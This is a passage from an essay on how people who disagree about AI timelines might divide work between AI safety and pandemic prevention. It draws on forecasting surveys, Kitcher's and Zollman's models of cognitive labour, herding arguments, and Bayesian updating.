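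The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel in mid-2025 and again nine months later how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 is a technology of the decade (like credit cards), 8 is one of the century (like electricity), and 9 is one of the millennium (like agriculture).

| Mean forecast | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
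| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Most participants (74%) were within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% had gone up and 11% had gone down by more than a point. Experts and superforecasters converged more over nine months of AI progress than the sceptics and the concerned had over eight weeks of argument, though the panel's design doesn't separate the effect of events from the effect of hearing what others thought.

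The AI Futures Project's forecasters came to agree faster. As late as August 2026, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November the whole team thought 2027 likely. They work closely together and use the same models, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether outsiders will come to agree with them.

People can therefore still disagree about timelines after a long argument, but a few years of strong evidence may end the disagreement. A plan to divide the work for a whole career shouldn't depend on the disagreement lasting.

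### A division of labour that needs no contract

While the disagreement lasts, it makes cooperation easier to sustain. Ruth works on AI safety because she thinks it does the most good, and Omar works on pandemics for the same reason. Neither is making a sacrifice, so neither has a motive to back out, and they need no deposits, receipts or penalties. The exchange across time and the swap between Ana and Ben had none of these advantages.

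There is little evidence that people sort themselves this way. In the 2023 study, all the concerned participants were experts and most of the sceptics were not, which fits the idea that people who worry about AI go into the field. But the organisers recruited both groups for their opinions. Working in the field could also make people more worried, since someone who takes a job in AI safety will spend years among people with short timelines.

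There are also clear exceptions, such as Snyder-Beattie and Conrad, who both have fairly short timelines but work outside AI. Some people in global health say that timelines play no part in their daily work, which is different from having long timelines. A good test would record students' timelines before they chose a field, follow the students for several years, and compare the effect of timelines with that of skills, friends and job offers.

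### Scientists who agree and still spread out

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. If all chemists work on the theory with slightly better evidence, nobody works on its rival, although the community would do better if some people did. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) mentions Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out. Even if du Toit was being unreasonable, geology benefited from his persistence.

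Kitcher's main point is that a community doesn't need such people if it has the right incentives. In his model, *N* chemists are trying to find the structure of a molecule, and there are two methods. If *n* people use method *i*, it succeeds with probability *pᵢ*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *pᵢ* is the method's chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Only one of the methods can work. The best number to put on the first method is

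*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

With ten chemists, *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, the best split is six on the better method and four on the other. With that split, they succeed 83% of the time. If all ten choose the better method, they succeed 60% of the time.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten use the better method, each has a 6% chance, and one of them could raise that to 12% by switching to the other method alone. Chemists keep switching until seven use the better method and three use the other, even though all ten still agree about which is better. The group then succeeds 81.5% of the time.

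A community can divide its labour even if its members all agree. But someone who switches to another method alone gains nothing if that method only works once enough people use it. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move everyone at once. A funder could do the same for a neglected part of pandemic prevention by paying for a whole team.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little, such as finding the structure of a molecule. It would make no sense to reward only whichever of AI safety and pandemic prevention succeeded first, because the world needs both to succeed. Credit for being first could still help spread researchers across rival approaches to alignment, where one success might be enough.

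Both accounts assume a lot of knowledge. Kitcher's chemists know how many colleagues are using each method and how likely each method is to work. Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, found that relaxing the idealizations can reverse the models' results. Nobody choosing between AI safety and biosecurity has figures as good as those chemists have, so public counts of who is working on what would be useful.

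### Stubbornness, and keeping quiet

In other models, disagreement can be useful. In some of these, doctors choose between an established treatment and a new one, and each uses whichever looks better and shares the results. A run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would show it was better. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman found that groups that share fewer results can be more reliable, because some doctors don't hear about the bad results and keep trying the new treatment. These groups also take longer to settle on an answer. In a 2010 follow-up, he found that giving the doctors extreme initial beliefs also keeps both treatments in use. But with both extreme beliefs and little communication, the group may never reach the truth, so he concluded that groups should aim for diversity that eventually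 ends.

In *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) varied the settings of these models and found that the benefit of sharing less often disappeared. They call decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". According to a summary in *What is the Zollman effect?*, the benefit arises only when it is hard to tell which option is better.

The mechanism doesn't apply to timelines, although they are a hard problem. In the model, only people who use the new treatment learn about it. Evidence about when AI will arrive comes from AI companies and from testers like METR, and it would keep coming even if Omar changed jobs. The model better fits uncertainty about whether a field's methods work. If everyone left pandemic prevention, nobody would find out whether a cheap bedroom cleanroom is practical.

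The economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch made a different argument for stubborn people in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001). They argued that overconfident entrepreneurs act on their own information and so reveal it to everyone else, while people who copy the majority don't reveal what they know.

For example, suppose people choose a field one after another, each with a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. If the first two choose the same field, the third should follow them even if her own hunch disagrees, because their two hunches outweigh hers. The fourth and everyone after should do the same. There is a 16% chance that the first two are both wrong, and a hundred later arrivals won't correct the mistake. If 101 people had all acted on their own hunches, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. The entrepreneurs often fail, so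 a group benefits from having some of them but not too many.

Ruth and Omar can reveal what they know by publishing their forecasts and reasons, which is easier than committing a career to a hunch. Careers may be more convincing than words, but Andreoni and Mylovanov's subjects gave less weight to information they had to infer from other people's actions.

### Believing one thing and working on another

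Given these models, one remedy might be for people to let their beliefs converge and divide only the work. Omar could change his estimate to 35% after listening to Ruth's arguments and still go to work on pandemics.

Kitcher raises a doubt about a version of this for scientists. If a scientist aims to hold true beliefs, she has the same reason to *pursue* the better-supported theory as to believe it, because working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more false beliefs. She has reason to work on the weaker theory only if she cares about what the whole community eventually finds out. This doubt applies much less to Omar, who isn't pursuing a theory. A stockpile of masks works equally well whether or not its builder expects AI in five years. Omar also already cares about the total good done, which is the attitude Kitcher's scientist would need.

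At a shared credence of 35%, the remedy loses very little value. The two kinds of work are worth almost the same in the original table, so Omar should stay in pandemic work if he is even 5% better at it. At a shared credence of 80%, a year of AI safety work is worth 8.4 and a year of other-risk work 2.8, so he should stay only if he is three times as good at pandemic work or AI safety is much more crowded.

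First impressions can still help to decide who does what. If the ten people in the earlier model all adopted their average credence, they would still have to decide which of them went into AI safety. They could let the four who originally had short timelines go first, since they probably know and care more about AI. Each person would need to keep track of both their credence before hearing the others and their credence now. The group should average the earlier credences, to avoid double counting, and plan with the current ones.

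The remedy is harder in practice than in theory, and someone like Omar would find sincere disagreement easier to live with. He has to explain to donors why he works on pandemics when he thinks AI might well come first, and he may find it hard to stay enthusiastic. After a few years among pandemic specialists, he may also drift back to 10%, because that makes his job feel more important.

### What protected disagreement costs

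If a community values disagreement because it keeps people in their current roles, its members have a reason not to change their minds. Someone who has spent fifteen years on pandemic prevention would like AI to arrive late, and someone who has left medicine for AI safety would like to have been right. A reader of the 2023 study argued that the concerned participants, who would be among the most important people in history if they were right, had more at stake than the superforecasters. A superforecaster who raised an estimate from 0.1% to 2% would lose almost nothing. Ord warned Wiblin about a related temptation, to treat broad uncertainty as permission to pick the most convenient timeline.

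People can also form factions around their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. People who change their minds only when their friends do may all keep their views for years and then all change them at once. Separate conferences, funders and forums for people with short and long timelines would make this worse.

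The most serious drawback is that people respond slowly to evidence. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a model had already reached three hours and six minutes. People who had grown attached to long timelines would have had an extra reason to explain that result away.

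Suppose Omar sees evidence that is five times as likely if AI is coming soon. It should raise his probability of AI coming soon from 10% to 36%, just above the break-even point in the original table. If he treats the evidence as only twice as likely, he ends up at 18% and stays in pandemic work. One such error does little harm, because the two jobs are worth almost the same at 36%. But if a second piece of evidence of the same strength arrives, he should be at 74%, where AI safety work is worth 7.9 and other-risk work 3.1. If he makes the same error again, he will be at 31% and still think he is in the right field.

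### If strong evidence moves everyone to one side

In the first group of ten, four people had a credence of 90% and six had 35%. Suppose they all see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is coming soon as if it isn't, and all respond correctly. The four move to 99% and the six to 84%, and the average rises from 57% to 90%.

All ten now think AI will probably come soon. If each chose a field on that basis alone, nobody would work on other risks. If they also consider one another's choices, four of the six people working on other risks move into AI safety and two stay. A joint plan based on the group's new average belief would leave only one person on other risks. The two who stay think there is an 84% chance that AI comes soon, but they stay because eight people already work on AI safety. They would have the same reason to stay if all ten had identical beliefs.

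Pandemic work may also keep some of its value if AI comes soon. With logarithmic returns and the relative values in the original table, the best share for AI safety at 90% credence in short timelines is 79%, compared with 90% in the simpler model.

Skill is still a reason to specialize, but people need a larger advantage. At a 90% credence in early AI, a unit of AI safety work is worth 9.2 and a unit of other-risk work 2.4. Ana is twice as productive in other-risk work, but unless AI safety is crowded, she would now have to be 3.8 times as productive to choose it. Her case for working on pandemics is stronger if AI will make epidemics more likely before it ends them. If other-risk work is worth 5 under early AI instead of 2, as in the earlier example, a unit of it is worth 5.1 at the same credence. Ana would then do 10.2 units of good in pandemics and 9.2 in AI safety. But she should choose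 masks over a ten-year training programme, because she expects to have only a few years.
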